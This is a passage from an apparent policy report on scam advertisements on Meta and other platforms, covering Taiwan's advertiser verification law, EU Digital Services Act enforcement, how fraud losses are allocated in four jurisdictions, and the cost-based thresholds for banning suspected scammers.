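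The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, which Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan* dates to 31 July 2024, closed this gap by extending verification to all advertisers. It also requires platforms to publish who placed and who paid for each advertisement. The Ministry of Digital Affairs applied the Act to Google, YouTube, Line, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which belong to four companies, and the detailed rules on verification took effect on 30 November 2024. Taipei Times (2024) reported that platforms risk a fine of up to NT$25 million (about US$780,000) if they leave up a fraudulent advertisement for more than 24 hours after an official notice.

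Meta's staff wrote that regulators had threatened to fine the company $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. They calculated that the fines would exceed everything Meta earned in Taiwan, so leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta then rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline.

The fines since then have been much smaller. In June 2025 the ministry fined Meta NT$15 million (about US$500,000) over 23 advertisements that did not disclose their sponsors, or about $22,000 per advertisement. Taipei Times (2025) called it the second fine for the same offence. In August the ministry fined Meta another NT$2.5 million for late removals. Taipei's city government had reported 1,763 infringements to Meta, of which 77 were advertisements that stayed up too long and 1,686 lacked proper details of the advertiser, according to the broadcaster TVBS. Meta had taken down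 95% of the material.

Taiwan fined Meta a total of about $590,000 in 2025. Meta estimated that advertisements breaking its rules against deception or banned products had earned it about $342 million a year there before the change. The threat of very large fines evidently had more effect than the actual fines, and it may weaken as Meta learns how much breaches actually cost. In August 2026 the ministry imposed two more fines of NT$5 million each. Meta replied that it had handled over 99% of notices on time, according to SETN's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*.

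### A fall of 96% or of 29%?

Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters in late 2025 that stricter rules had cut the rate of investment scam advertisements by 96% over the previous year, and the rate of advertisements impersonating people by 94%. Meta's own tests found that verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by up to 29% in the markets that required it.

Both results could be true because they measure different things. The ministry's figures cover two types of scam over a year, while Meta tested the immediate effect of verification on scam advertisements generally. The ministry's figures also reflect Taiwan's other measures. Taiwan built an AI system to scan advertisements on Meta's platforms and set up a public reporting portal. It also gave the platforms fraud patterns, which they used to train their detection models, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. The portal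 had received a million reports by July 2026 and led to more than 500,000 removals, at a cost of about NT$111 (under US$4) each, according to CNA's *數發部網路詐騙通報破百萬 下架成本降至每件111元* (2026). Meta's 29% is the better estimate of the effect of verification alone.

The ministry was also defending its own policy, and the Reuters article does not explain how the ministry calculated the percentages. Meta had reason to play down a measure it did not want, though its staff wrote the analysis for colleagues and elsewhere accepted that verification works. They found that unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted their details, which helps to explain why the effect was not larger. If that compares total amounts, a third of the problematic advertising came from advertisers who had identified themselves. Some scammers will always find someone who can pass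 verification, or take over an honest firm's account.

A government that measures scam advertisements by searching for them can also be misled. When Japan was considering compulsory verification, Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people there typed into its public advertisement library. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams that came up, until almost none did. Japan did not impose the rule, and Meta added the method to a "general global playbook". Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, says this is not misleading because the deleted advertisements also disappear from the platform. But the searches then make the rest of the platform look cleaner than it is. Reuters does not say that Meta did this in Taiwan. Still, an official would most naturally search for investment scams and impersonation.

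Money lost would be a better test, but the available figure is a two-year total, which does not show whether losses rose or fell. SETN's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*, a report on a September 2026 press conference by opposition legislators, says the government's fraud dashboard showed losses of NT$164.3 billion (more than US$5 billion) over two years. Losses that large show that a 96% drop in one type of advertisement has not come close to ending fraud. The legislators said that Meta's platforms carried 90% of scam advertisements and that fines averaged only NT$31,000 (about US$1,000) a case.

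Scammers keep trying to advertise in Taiwan. Meta reports that it removed more than 3.1 million scam advertisements there between January and mid-July 2026 and disabled over 40,000 advertising accounts (蘇, 2026, *Meta最新數據公開！2026年主動下架 310萬詐騙廣告*).

### Where the blocked advertisements went

Criminologists use the term displacement for offenders responding to a barrier by moving elsewhere. In Singapore, scammers had to notice that certain faces no longer worked and choose others. Under Taiwan's rule, Meta's software automatically moved advertisements elsewhere.

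An advertiser on Facebook can choose several countries for one campaign, and the software divides the budget among them. If a scammer chooses Taiwan, Japan and Australia and submits no identity documents, Facebook stops showing the advertisement in Taiwan once Taiwan requires verification. The software then uses the remaining budget to show the advertisement more often in Japan and Australia, without the scammer doing anything.

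Meta found this pattern in its own experiments. According to a March 2025 document, revenue from the blocked advertisements had been "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and the same would happen with harm. Another analysis concluded that Meta would only relocate scams unless it enforced verification everywhere. This is fairly strong evidence that advertisements moved, because Meta's own staff ran the tests and had no obvious reason to invent such an unflattering result. It is weaker evidence about victims, because Reuters gives no figure for the harm that moved, and an advertisement written for Taiwanese investors will probably persuade fewer people in Australia. Some of the reduction in Taiwan was therefore probably a real reduction worldwide, but nobody outside Meta can say how much.

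Meta could have avoided the problem by verifying advertisers in every country, which would take less than six weeks per country, according to its documents. It estimated that this would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue from advertisers it would have to turn away. In late 2024, its managers decided instead to concentrate on countries where they feared regulation soon. They also limited how much revenue anti-scam work could cost the company. Stone disputes that Meta acts only when forced, but the company has a clear incentive to do so, which means that a strict government may gain partly at the expense of lenient ones. AI providers that verified API customers in only some countries could face a similar problem.

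Hong Kong, where the physiotherapist lost HK$5 million after following a Facebook advertisement, has no such requirement. In July 2025 a Meta lobbyist told colleagues that the city's financial regulators had relaxed rules that would have forced platforms to verify financial advertisers. Meta's staff had helped draft a voluntary "anti-scam charter" in place of those rules, and the lobbyist noted that its final wording contained no new commitments. The regulators told Reuters that they lacked the power to require verification themselves.

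## How well does acting on reports work in the European Union?

People who report a scam advertisement to a platform in the European Union often get no result, although the law entitles them to a decision. The Digital Services Act sets a procedure for reports and gives the largest platforms a general duty to reduce the risks their services create, whereas the orders in Singapore and Taiwan tell platforms which measures to take against scams. Consumer groups tested the reporting procedure in the winter of 2025–26. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's handling of scam advertisements breached the general duty.

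### What the Act requires

Under Article 16, anyone can report content they believe is illegal. The platform must confirm that it received the report, decide on it carefully and not arbitrarily, and tell the person what it decided and how to challenge the decision. The person can challenge it first through the platform's own complaints system and then through an independent dispute body.

A platform can also lose its safe harbour because of a report, but only if a careful reader could tell, without a detailed legal examination, that the reported content was illegal. A report of an advertisement for an "online investment expert", like the one in the Hong Kong case, would probably not meet that standard unless the person who made it could show that the expert had no licence.

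Several other rules support the reporting procedure. Platforms must prioritize reports from trusted flaggers, which national regulators appoint, and must suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. Online marketplaces must collect traders' names, addresses, identity documents and payment details before letting them sell. This rule does little against scam advertisements, because an advertiser on Facebook who sends people to a separate website isn't selling through Facebook. The largest platforms must also keep a public, searchable archive of the advertisements they show, including who paid for them.

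Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act contain the general duty. They apply to services that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). These services must assess the "systemic risks" that arise from their design or use, including the spread of illegal content, and take effective measures against them. Independent auditors check the results. The Act leaves the choice of measures largely to the company, within the limits of the ban on general monitoring.

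### The consumer groups' test

BEUC, a federation of national consumer organisations, tested the procedure with its members in 12 EU countries and Albania between December 2025 and March 2026. According to BEUC's *Sponsored by Scammers* (2026), the groups mostly searched the platforms' advertisement archives for words such as "loan", "cash" and "cryptocurrency". They picked out advertisements that looked blatantly illegal, for example because the firm was missing from the official registers of financial companies or because the text promised a loan without any checks. They reported each advertisement with their reasons and recorded what happened. Some reports came from individual users, others from consumer organisations or trusted flaggers.

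| Platform | Reported | Removed after the report | Rejected | Ignored | Gone before review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 503 | 146 | 216 | 90 | 51 |
| TikTok | 360 | 79 | 74 | 73 | 134 |
| Google | 30 | 18 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 893 | 243 | 297 | 168 | 185 |

In BEUC's *Consumer groups file complaints against Meta, TikTok and Google* (2026), platforms took down 27% of the reported advertisements and rejected or ignored 52% of the reports. The remaining 21% had disappeared before anyone reviewed them. TikTok's overall removal rate was lower than Meta's because more of its advertisements had already disappeared. Of the advertisements still online at review, Meta and TikTok removed similar shares, 32% and 35%. Google removed 60%, but 30 reports are too few for a ranking, and BEUC says it lacked the resources to collect more.

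Scammers often run an advertisement for only a few hours and then switch to a slightly different version, so a platform that takes days to review a report will find the advertisement gone. Its disappearance is not much of a success, because people have already seen it.

### What the test can and cannot show

Google and Meta rejected the complaint that BEUC and 29 of its members filed on 21 May 2026. Google called it "inherently flawed", as the Reuters journalist Foo reported. Google said it blocks over 99% of rule-breaking advertisements before they run. Meta said it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, according to Dawn's *Google, Meta, TikTok hit by EU consumer complaints*.

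Both these figures and BEUC's can be true. The groups looked for advertisements that had got past the platforms' filters, so their sample can't show how many scams the filters stop. The companies' percentages appear to count only advertisements that the company itself judged to break its rules. If Meta wrongly rejects a report, its total leaves out that advertisement.

The complainants also decided what counted as illegal, nobody independent checked their decisions, and some of them look debatable. BEUC treats phrases such as "fast loan" as a likely breach of a new EU directive on consumer credit, but that directive applies only from November 2026, months after the test ended. The advertisements may well have broken older national limits on the cost of loans, or the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices. Even so, a lender who charges an illegal rate is not necessarily running a scam,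 and some of the 297 rejections were probably defensible.

The platforms' inconsistent answers are better evidence, because a platform that answers two similar reports differently must be wrong at least once, whether or not the advertisements were illegal. The groups reported two Meta advertisements that promised "fast loans without verification" in identical words, and used the same legal argument for both. Meta rejected one report and replied to the other that it was unclear what law the advertisement broke. TikTok removed one of two similar advertisements and said that the report on the other lacked evidence.

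Some failures were procedural. Meta's form asks for a link to the advertisement, but the groups found that Meta rejected every report containing one and responded only when they entered the advertisement's ID number instead. Google took 22 days to answer one report, and then asked for a web address. The groups used Meta's internal appeal nine times and got two advertisements removed. Ordinary users would probably do worse, since few can cite the relevant directive.

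### Trusted flaggers get better answers

BEUC says Meta took down almost all the advertisements that trusted flaggers reported, but it gives no separate figures for them and does not show that they were otherwise comparable to other reported advertisements. Earlier results were less encouraging. In 2025, BEUC's German member vzbv reported 60 advertisements on 13 platforms and got 28 removed.

The bigger problem is that there are few trusted flaggers and many scam advertisements. In October 2025 the EU had 46 trusted flaggers in 17 member states, and only about a third of them covered fraud, according to *Investment scammers slip through cracks in EU Big Tech law* (McNamara, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025). Neither governments nor platforms pay them. Meta accepted no more than 20 links in each of their reports. Debunk EU, a small Lithuanian organisation, said it had reported more than a million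 suspected investment scam advertisements by the end of September 2025, which would take over 50,000 reports at 20 links each.

Valentine Auer, who leads an online fraud team in Vienna, said that Meta often removed a few advertisements within days but stopped responding when her team sent larger batches. A Greek flagger said that decisions could take up to a month, though Meta had removed one fake video of a British investor right away. By the time the flagger found that video, 12.3 million users had seen it.

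Flaggers also depend on the advertisement archives, which work badly. Google's archive can be searched only by an advertiser's name or website, so a search for "loan" finds only advertisers with that word in their name or website. BEUC's groups found that Meta's archive crashed often and showed only a first batch of advertisements to people who were not logged in. Auer says some advertisements that users see on Meta's services never appear in the archive. Despite these serious faults, the archives let flaggers search for scams that no victim has reported, whereas nobody outside an AI provider can search the text its models have written for customers.

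### Removing advertisements but keeping advertisers

A report usually covers one advertisement, but a scam campaign may use thousands. The Spanish fact-checking foundation Maldita identified 67,000 fraudulent advertisements from 170 Facebook accounts with blue verification badges, or nearly 400 per account. Closing those accounts would have done more than any realistic number of reports.

The Act's rule on repeat offenders should help here, but Meta, TikTok and Google have each declared zero suspensions under it in their transparency reports, according to BEUC. They do close accounts. Meta, for example, says it removed 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The companies probably close accounts under their own terms of service and do not count these closures as suspensions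 under the Act. That makes it hard for a regulator to tell whether they apply the rule at all.

BEUC's examples suggest that many advertisers stay active despite repeated reports. Google closed the accounts of three of the 20 advertisers that the groups reported. On Facebook, an advertiser called "Fast Loan" was still active after Meta removed three of its four reported advertisements. A summary of Reset Tech's research on misleading health advertisements, published by the Social Science Research Council, describes networks of Facebook pages that Meta allowed to advertise for years despite repeated violations.

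### From reports to risk: the case against Meta

In September 2025 the Commission looked beyond individual reports and asked Apple, Google, Microsoft and the accommodation site Booking for information about financial scams, including how they check the businesses that use their services. By late June 2026 it had not decided whether to open formal proceedings against any of them, according to *EU weighs next steps for Apple, Booking, Google, Microsoft over financial scams* (Brandstätter, 2026).

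The case against Meta is older and has gone further. The Commission opened the proceedings in April 2024, and its investigators have since drawn on Meta's answers to requests for information, outside evidence, and complaints that came through the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. *EU Investigates Meta Over AI-Driven Fraudulent Ads*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, gave the mistaken impression in August 2026 that the Commission had just launched an investigation.

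The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns millions of scam advertisements that have appeared on European users' screens billions of times. The Commission's main criticisms are that Meta did not properly assess how likely and how severe the risk was, and that its countermeasures were inadequate. It says Meta's assessment neglected familiar tactics in particular, such as AI-generated videos in which public figures seem to have profited from an investment. It also says Meta lacked measures to detect the fake accounts that scammers create to post large numbers of advertisements, often automatically, and did not give users adequate tools for reporting them.

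According to the Commission, the risk stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessments. BEUC had already found that the words "scam" and "fraud" do not appear in Meta's September 2024 assessment.

This approach avoids the main difficulty with reports, which is showing that a particular loan advertisement was illegal. As under the British duties, the regulator has to show that the company's arrangements as a whole fell short. The Commission also has internal documents that a consumer group cannot get.

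The Commission suggests that Meta could verify advertisers, make it easy to report many advertisements at once, train its reviewers better, exchange warnings with banks and look for scams proactively. Several of these measures go well beyond acting on reports, and advertiser verification resembles what Taiwan requires by statute. Meta can propose other measures instead, provided they work.

When one company verifies its advertisers, it can also push scams to another. Google began checking financial advertisers in Ireland in October 2024. Paul O'Brien, head of financial crime intelligence at the Bank of Ireland, told McNamara and colleagues that certain investment scams had since moved from Google to Meta. He gave no figures, but his bank sees victims of scams on both platforms. At the time, Meta required such checks in Australia, India, Taiwan and the UK, but nowhere in the EU.

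Meta rejects the findings and says it already uses advertiser verification and AI tools against impersonation. It can now inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be more than $12 billion based on Meta's 2025 revenue of over $200 billion.

### Fines on other grounds

No company has yet paid a fine under the Act for failing to deal with scam advertisements, and fines for other breaches have been much smaller than the maximum of 6% of turnover. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly over its advertisement archive, and the shopping platform Temu €200 million in May 2026. Both fines were well below that limit (PPC Land, 2026). According to *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026), the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million in July 2026 for failing to stop sales of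 counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products. This was its largest fine under the Act at that point.

Temu's fine is the most useful comparison because it also concerned a failure to deal with systemic risk, though the risk was illegal products. It shows that the Commission can take a case about poor risk management through to a penalty. Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026) reports that after the fine, in October 2026, the Commission backed Temu's plan to fix the problems.

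Meta could avoid a fine by offering binding commitments before the final decision, in effect a settlement. BEUC has asked the Commission to let consumer groups comment on any such offer. The terms could matter more than a fine, because if Meta agreed to verify every advertiser across the EU, advertisements blocked in one member state could no longer move to another, as those blocked in Taiwan moved elsewhere. They could still move outside the EU.

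## Who pays when a scam gets through?

A fine on Meta would go into the EU's budget, not to the people who lost money to its advertisers. Lawmakers disagree about who should bear those losses. In Britain, banks pay. The EU has agreed that banks should pay for certain scams, and platforms may have to cover some of the cost. Australia plans to divide losses among the companies that failed in their duties. In the United States, victims mostly have to sue to recover their money.

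Who bears the loss depends largely on who made the payment. If a thief steals a banking password and empties the account, the payment is unauthorised, and banks in all four places generally have to refund it. If a scammer deceives the victim into sending the money herself, the payment is authorised. The four systems differ in how they treat losses from authorised payments, which include the Hong Kong physiotherapist's transfers and most payments in investment scams.

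### Britain charges the banks

Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse customers whom scammers trick into sending money to another UK account. The limit is £85,000 a claim. The software vendor Binar notes that the EU's new rules have no cap. The victim's bank pays the customer, then recovers half from the bank that received the money. The victim's bank can deduct up to £100, and it can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

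A bank owes this money even if it did nothing wrong, so it can pay less only by stopping more scams. That gives it a good reason to hold suspicious transfers and call the customer. Receiving banks owe half, so they also have a reason to close the accounts scammers use to collect money, which previously cost them little.

Banks are the last to get a chance to stop a scam. By the time a victim makes the transfer, she may have spent weeks chatting with a friendly assistant who has told her what to say if the bank calls. The company that sold the advertisement could have acted earlier, and probably more cheaply, but it pays nothing. Binar cites a report by Revolut, an online bank, that around 75% of this kind of fraud starts on social platforms. Revolut has an interest in that figure because it has to pay such claims, but even a much lower share would leave banks paying for many scams that began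 where they couldn't see them.

Some British politicians, including the Home Affairs Committee of MPs, have suggested a fraud levy, according to Vixio's *UK Payment Regulator's APP Fraud Investigation*. A flat charge would give platforms no new reason to remove scams, so to create one, the levy would have to rise with the number of scams on each service.

### The EU lets banks bill platforms, within narrow limits

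The EU's Payment Services Regulation is not yet law. National governments adopted the text on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). The European Parliament's economic committee approved it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). The Regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, which would be autumn 2028 at the earliest, even with quick publication.

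The EU regulation's most disputed provision makes platforms liable to banks. In the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, Parliament negotiator René Repasi called this a win and said that platforms would have to reimburse banks "in certain cases". Under Article 78(1a) of the final text, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a platform owes a bank compensation only if it has lost its safe harbour under the Digital Services Act. In practice, this means that the platform knew about illegal content and did not remove it promptly.

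The content must also have led either to an unauthorised payment, for example after a fake login page captured the customer's password, or to a payment the customer made because a fraudster posed as her bank through a channel that seemed to belong to it. An advertisement for a fake investment normally leads to neither, so the platform would owe nothing however many people had reported the advertisement. The Portugal Brief notes that the refund right also excludes scams in which a stranger poses as a relative, a police officer or a courier.

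Victims of these other scams get a refund only if a bank made a mistake. Both banks must check each transaction for signs of fraud, and the victim's bank must refund her if it cannot show that both did so. The victim also bears no loss if her bank had objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud but did not suspend the payment, though an unusual payment is not in itself such a reason. The receiving bank must send the money back if the evidence of fraud is "clear and incontrovertible". A bank that pays because of its own failure has no claim against the platform under Article 78(1a).

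For unauthorised payments, the Regulation is in one respect less generous to customers than current law. In October 2026 the EU's highest court ruled on the case of a Polish bank customer who lost about €700 through a fake link. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) explains that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment at once, even if it believes the customer was grossly negligent, and can seek the money back from her afterwards. Under the Regulation, a bank with good reason to suspect gross negligence can withhold the refund for up to 15 business days while it investigates.

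A platform becomes liable only once it knows about a scam, so banks will have a strong reason to report scams to platforms, which the Regulation also requires them to do. Platforms will have a reason to respond quickly. But, as under the old hosting rules, they will also have an incentive not to look for scams themselves. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, criticises the Regulation for binding platforms less strictly than banks, and argues that platforms need to disrupt scams before anyone pays. Technology companies object to being liable at all. Their trade association, CCIA Europe, called the Parliament's approach "dangerous and misguided" and said the deal sided with big banks and telecoms companies, according to Finextra.

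For investment scams, Article 59b will probably matter more than liability. The largest platforms and search engines will have to ask anyone who advertises a regulated financial service for an authorisation or registration number, and refuse those who don't supply one. They will also have to make their best efforts to check the number, for example against official registers, as far as automated tools allow. This check has the same loophole as Ofcom's.

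### Australia divides the bill among those at fault

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework covers banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms in a single law. The Act took effect in February 2025 but bound nobody until the government designated the three sectors in May 2026. The main duties start on 31 March 2027, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

The Act has six principles. Under the governance principle, a company needs policies and targets for combating scams, which a senior officer must certify every year. The company must also take reasonable steps to prevent and detect scams, and to disrupt those it has information about. It must report that information to the regulator, a duty that will take effect by the end of 2027. It must also respond to customers by giving them an easy way to report scams and a complaints procedure.

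The phrase "reasonable steps" has no fixed meaning, so the government is writing codes for each sector. The draft code for banks includes checking that the payee's name matches the account, warning customers about specific risks and blocking accounts linked to scams. Whether a company followed its code is the main factor in deciding if it took reasonable steps, but the codes are only a minimum, and a large or risky business may have to do more. In Britain, by contrast, a platform that follows Ofcom's code has done enough to meet its duty. The Australian test gives companies a reason to keep improving, but leaves them less certain of what the law requires. The Act gives them some legal protection if they block an honest customer while investigating a suspected scam.

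The maximum penalty for a company is the largest of about A$50 million, a multiple of what it gained, or a share of its turnover. Victims can also sue for losses that a breach caused. Since few people would go to court over a few thousand dollars, the government has proposed simpler rules for complaints. Companies would automatically refund verified losses below A$3,000. For larger losses, the companies that breached their duties would pay, in equal shares unless the circumstances were exceptional. The Australian Government's *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework) Rules 2026* (2026), made on 31 August, cover definitions and exemptions but leave refunds for later.

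Equal shares are simple but crude, because a platform that ignored a hundred reports would pay the same as a bank that sent one warning too late. Each company would also gain by showing that others had breached their duties, since a third company at fault would cut its share from a half to a third. HSF Kramer notes that the companies would have to assess their own compliance and agree on a settlement with the customer, which could be slow. If they don't settle, the customer is expected to be able to turn to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, an independent body. The guidelines would assign no share to companies outside the three sectors, including an AI provider whose model wrote the scammer's messages.

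### Americans have to sue

American banks generally do not have to refund transfers that customers authorised, so victims have tried to recover their losses from platforms. Section 230 is the main obstacle to these claims. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs had followed Facebook and Instagram advertisements into WhatsApp groups, where scammers persuaded them to buy a Chinese penny stock. They alleged that Meta's AI advertising tools had generated some of the false text and images. On 24 March 2026, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, held that Section 230 did not protect Meta at that stage, because a company that helps create false content does more than carry it.

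On the same day, the judge dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*. The plaintiffs had said that scammers used their likenesses to promote shares and that Meta's algorithms amplified the advertisements. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* reports that the judge considered the targeting tools "content neutral on their own". Together, the rulings suggest that an American platform may distribute a scam advertisement without liability but risks liability if its software helps to write one.

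*Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests reading *Bouck* to mean that Section 230 has limited application to anything new that a generative model produces. That would matter to AI providers well beyond advertising. Judge Seeborg also rejected Meta's argument that it had not noticed the fraud because software reviewed the advertisements, saying that Meta had chosen to use the software and could not then plead ignorance. Goldman, a law professor, finds this reasoning superficial because the judge did not really address when a company knows what its software has processed.

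The plaintiffs' success lasted less than three months. They had got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to write the false statements. But a federal statute bars many class actions under state law over false statements connected with buying listed shares. Seeborg reasoned in June that, if Meta had helped to write the statements, the statute covered the case, and he dismissed it. Another judge followed him in two similar cases in July. The statute might not block claims by people who lost money to a fake trading app and never bought a real share. Even so, banks that hope lawsuits will force Meta to curb scam advertisements should not expect relief soon, according to American Banker.

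Governments can also sue, as the US Virgin Islands did in December 2025, accusing Meta of facilitating scam advertisements and profiting from them. The complaint relies heavily on Reuters' report that Meta had projected about 10% of its 2024 revenue, some $16 billion, from advertisements for scams, illegal gambling and banned products, according to the Deccan Herald's *Meta is sued by US Virgin Islands over ads for scams* (2025). The territory is seeking civil penalties, restitution and other remedies, VI Consortium reports. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, pointed to earlier statements calling such allegations baseless and said that users' reports of scams had halved in 18 months (Aaj TV's *Meta is sued by US Virgin Islands over ads for scams*).

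The case has not yet produced a ruling on scams. By 1 September 2026 Meta was seeking its dismissal, and the judge was considering whether the exchange of evidence should continue in the meantime, according to Simon (2026), *Meta Seeks to Halt USVI Discovery Even After $18B Settlement*. That settlement resolved American states' separate claims about harm to children. Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026) reports that in August a federal appeals court rejected Meta's and TikTok's claim that Section 230 made them immune from lawsuits over social media addiction. The ruling may encourage other plaintiffs, but the addiction cases concern how the companies designed their services, while a scam case usually concerns what an advertiser said.

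A US House committee advanced a package of bills on 30 June 2026 that would give banks more flexibility to combat payment fraud, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Gain New Fraud Tools as House Panel Advances Payments Bills* (2026). That flexibility might stop some payments, but it would not make platforms share the losses.

### One £10,000 loss under four systems

Suppose a woman sees a Facebook advertisement for an investment scheme. Another user reported the advertisement two days earlier, but Meta has not acted. She transfers £10,000, or the equivalent in her own currency, to an account at another bank in her country, and the scammer moves the money on before anyone can stop it.

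| System | The victim loses | The banks pay | Meta pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Up to £100 | At least £9,900, shared equally | Nothing |
| EU, from about 2028 | £10,000, unless a bank failed in its checks | Nothing, or £10,000 after such a failure | Nothing |
| Australia, as proposed | Nothing if any of the companies breached its duties, otherwise £10,000 | An equal share for each bank in breach | An equal share if in breach |
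| United States | £10,000 | Nothing | Nothing, unless a lawsuit succeeds |

The earlier report makes a difference only in Australia, where two days without action on a clear report would be good evidence that Meta had not taken reasonable steps to disrupt the scam. If Meta alone was at fault, it would pay the whole £10,000. If the receiving bank had also ignored warning signs, each would pay £5,000.

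The EU result changes if the advertisement imitates the woman's bank and leads to a fake login page, and the thief then makes the transfer. Her bank would have to refund her unless she had been grossly negligent, and could then try to recover the money from Meta. The bank would have to show that the report was clear enough to give Meta knowledge of illegal content, and that two days was too slow. The second point could be disputed, because the Digital Services Act requires prompt removal but sets no specific deadline. In Britain the bank would refund her and Meta would still pay nothing.

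In internal documents that Reuters obtained, Meta estimated that broader liability could cost it up to $9.3 billion in Europe and Britain. Its estimate for verifying every advertiser worldwide, applied to its 2025 revenue, is nearly $12 billion at most. If the two estimates cover similar periods, liability in Europe and Britain alone would give Meta much of the financial reason it needs to verify advertisers everywhere. But Meta made the liability estimate before the EU settled its final text, which leaves out most investment scams, and Britain does not make platforms pay at all. Meta will probably owe far less than it estimated and face far less pressure to change.

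## How does a platform decide when to act on a suspected scammer?

A platform can rarely prove that an advertiser is a scammer, so it has to decide how much suspicion is enough. Large platforms mostly leave this to software that estimates the probability of fraud and acts at thresholds the company sets. Under British law a platform must treat a post as illegal once it has reasonable grounds to infer fraud, but none of the laws described so far expresses such a standard as a percentage. Most of what outsiders know about real thresholds comes from the internal Meta documents that Reuters obtained.

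### From signals to a probability

Suppose the "investment expert" from the Hong Kong case wants to advertise on Facebook. Meta learns little from the sign-up form, which for most advertisers requires only an email address or phone number, a name and a date of birth. The account's age is more useful, because Meta's staff found in 2022 that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. Payment details can link the account to others that used the same card. Meta's software can also check whether the advertisement links to a page imitating a known company, compare faces in the advertisement with those of public figures, and count users' complaints.

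Scammers prepare for these checks. Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese advertising business, reported that Chinese firms sell tools for disguising fraudulent advertisements as harmless ones. Some advertisers also use AI to forge documents in case Meta asks who they are.

Few of these signals mean much alone, since a new account with a foreign card may belong to an immigrant opening a shop. Engineers therefore train the software on past cases that reviewers have labelled, and it learns how much weight to give each combination of signals. Meta (2026) describes newer systems that analyse text, images and context together to find fake fan sentiment or profiles that misleadingly suggest a link with a celebrity. It is unclear how well these systems work. Meta credited AI with better detection in 2025 but gave no accuracy rates, according to PPC Land's *Meta removes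 134 million scam ads in 2025 amid expanding fraud crisis*.

### What Meta does at each level of suspicion

Before an advertiser bids for space on Facebook or Instagram, Meta's software calculates the probability that the advertiser is committing fraud. Meta bans the advertiser only if that probability is at least 95%, according to the documents. A likely scammer below that threshold can keep advertising but must pay more to win each auction, a surcharge that Meta's staff call a "penalty bid". Meta can also send an ad to a human reviewer, or remove a single ad without banning the advertiser.

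The surcharge should reduce scams, because a scammer who pays more per viewer reaches fewer people for the same money. It will do least against the most profitable scams, since someone who can take HK$5 million from one victim can afford expensive advertising. Meta also earns more from each scam advertisement that still runs, which offsets some of its lost revenue. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. The lower revenue supports his account, since a scheme to profit from scammers should have raised it.

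Scam advertisements that stay up can also reach the people most likely to fall for them, because Meta's software chooses advertisements according to a user's interests. Someone who clicks on one scam will probably see more.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that an advertiser is a scammer. If the platform blocks the advertiser, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, and the mistake costs C, the cost of blocking a legitimate customer. If it lets the advertiser through, it makes a mistake with probability p, and that mistake costs H, the harm a scammer does. Correct decisions cost nothing in this simple version. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

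(1 − p) × C < p × H

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + H).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, is the usual reference for this rule. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If wrongly blocking an honest advertiser costs $1,000, the rule gives these thresholds:

| Harm from letting one scammer through | Block when the probability of fraud exceeds |
|---|---|
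| $53 | 95% |
| $250 | 80% |
| $1,000 | 50% |
| $4,000 | 20% |
| $19,000 | 5% |

Human review makes sense when the case is unclear. Suppose a review costs c, the reviewer always reaches the right answer, and the advertisement stays offline during the review. Review is better than letting the advertiser through when p × H > c, and better than blocking when (1 − p) × C > c. If C and H are both $1,000 and a review costs $20, the platform should review every advertiser whose probability of being a scammer is between 2% and 98%. *FraudFox* (2026) applies similar reasoning to online shop orders, weighing the probability of fraud against the order's value and the cost of an investigation. It finds that the boundary between accepting and investigating is a hyperbola, so a more valuable order justifies investigation at a lower probability of fraud.

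The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, says a company can safely use the theoretical threshold if its data are representative and its model is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the cases it scores at 70% are fraud. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) tested the same formula on a filter for malicious edits and found that the best threshold in practice was consistently higher than the theoretical one. When a false alarm was counted as more than 30 times as bad as a missed case, the best threshold was 100%, which made the filter useless. A company might therefore set a high threshold because it doesn't trust its software.

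### What a 95% threshold implies

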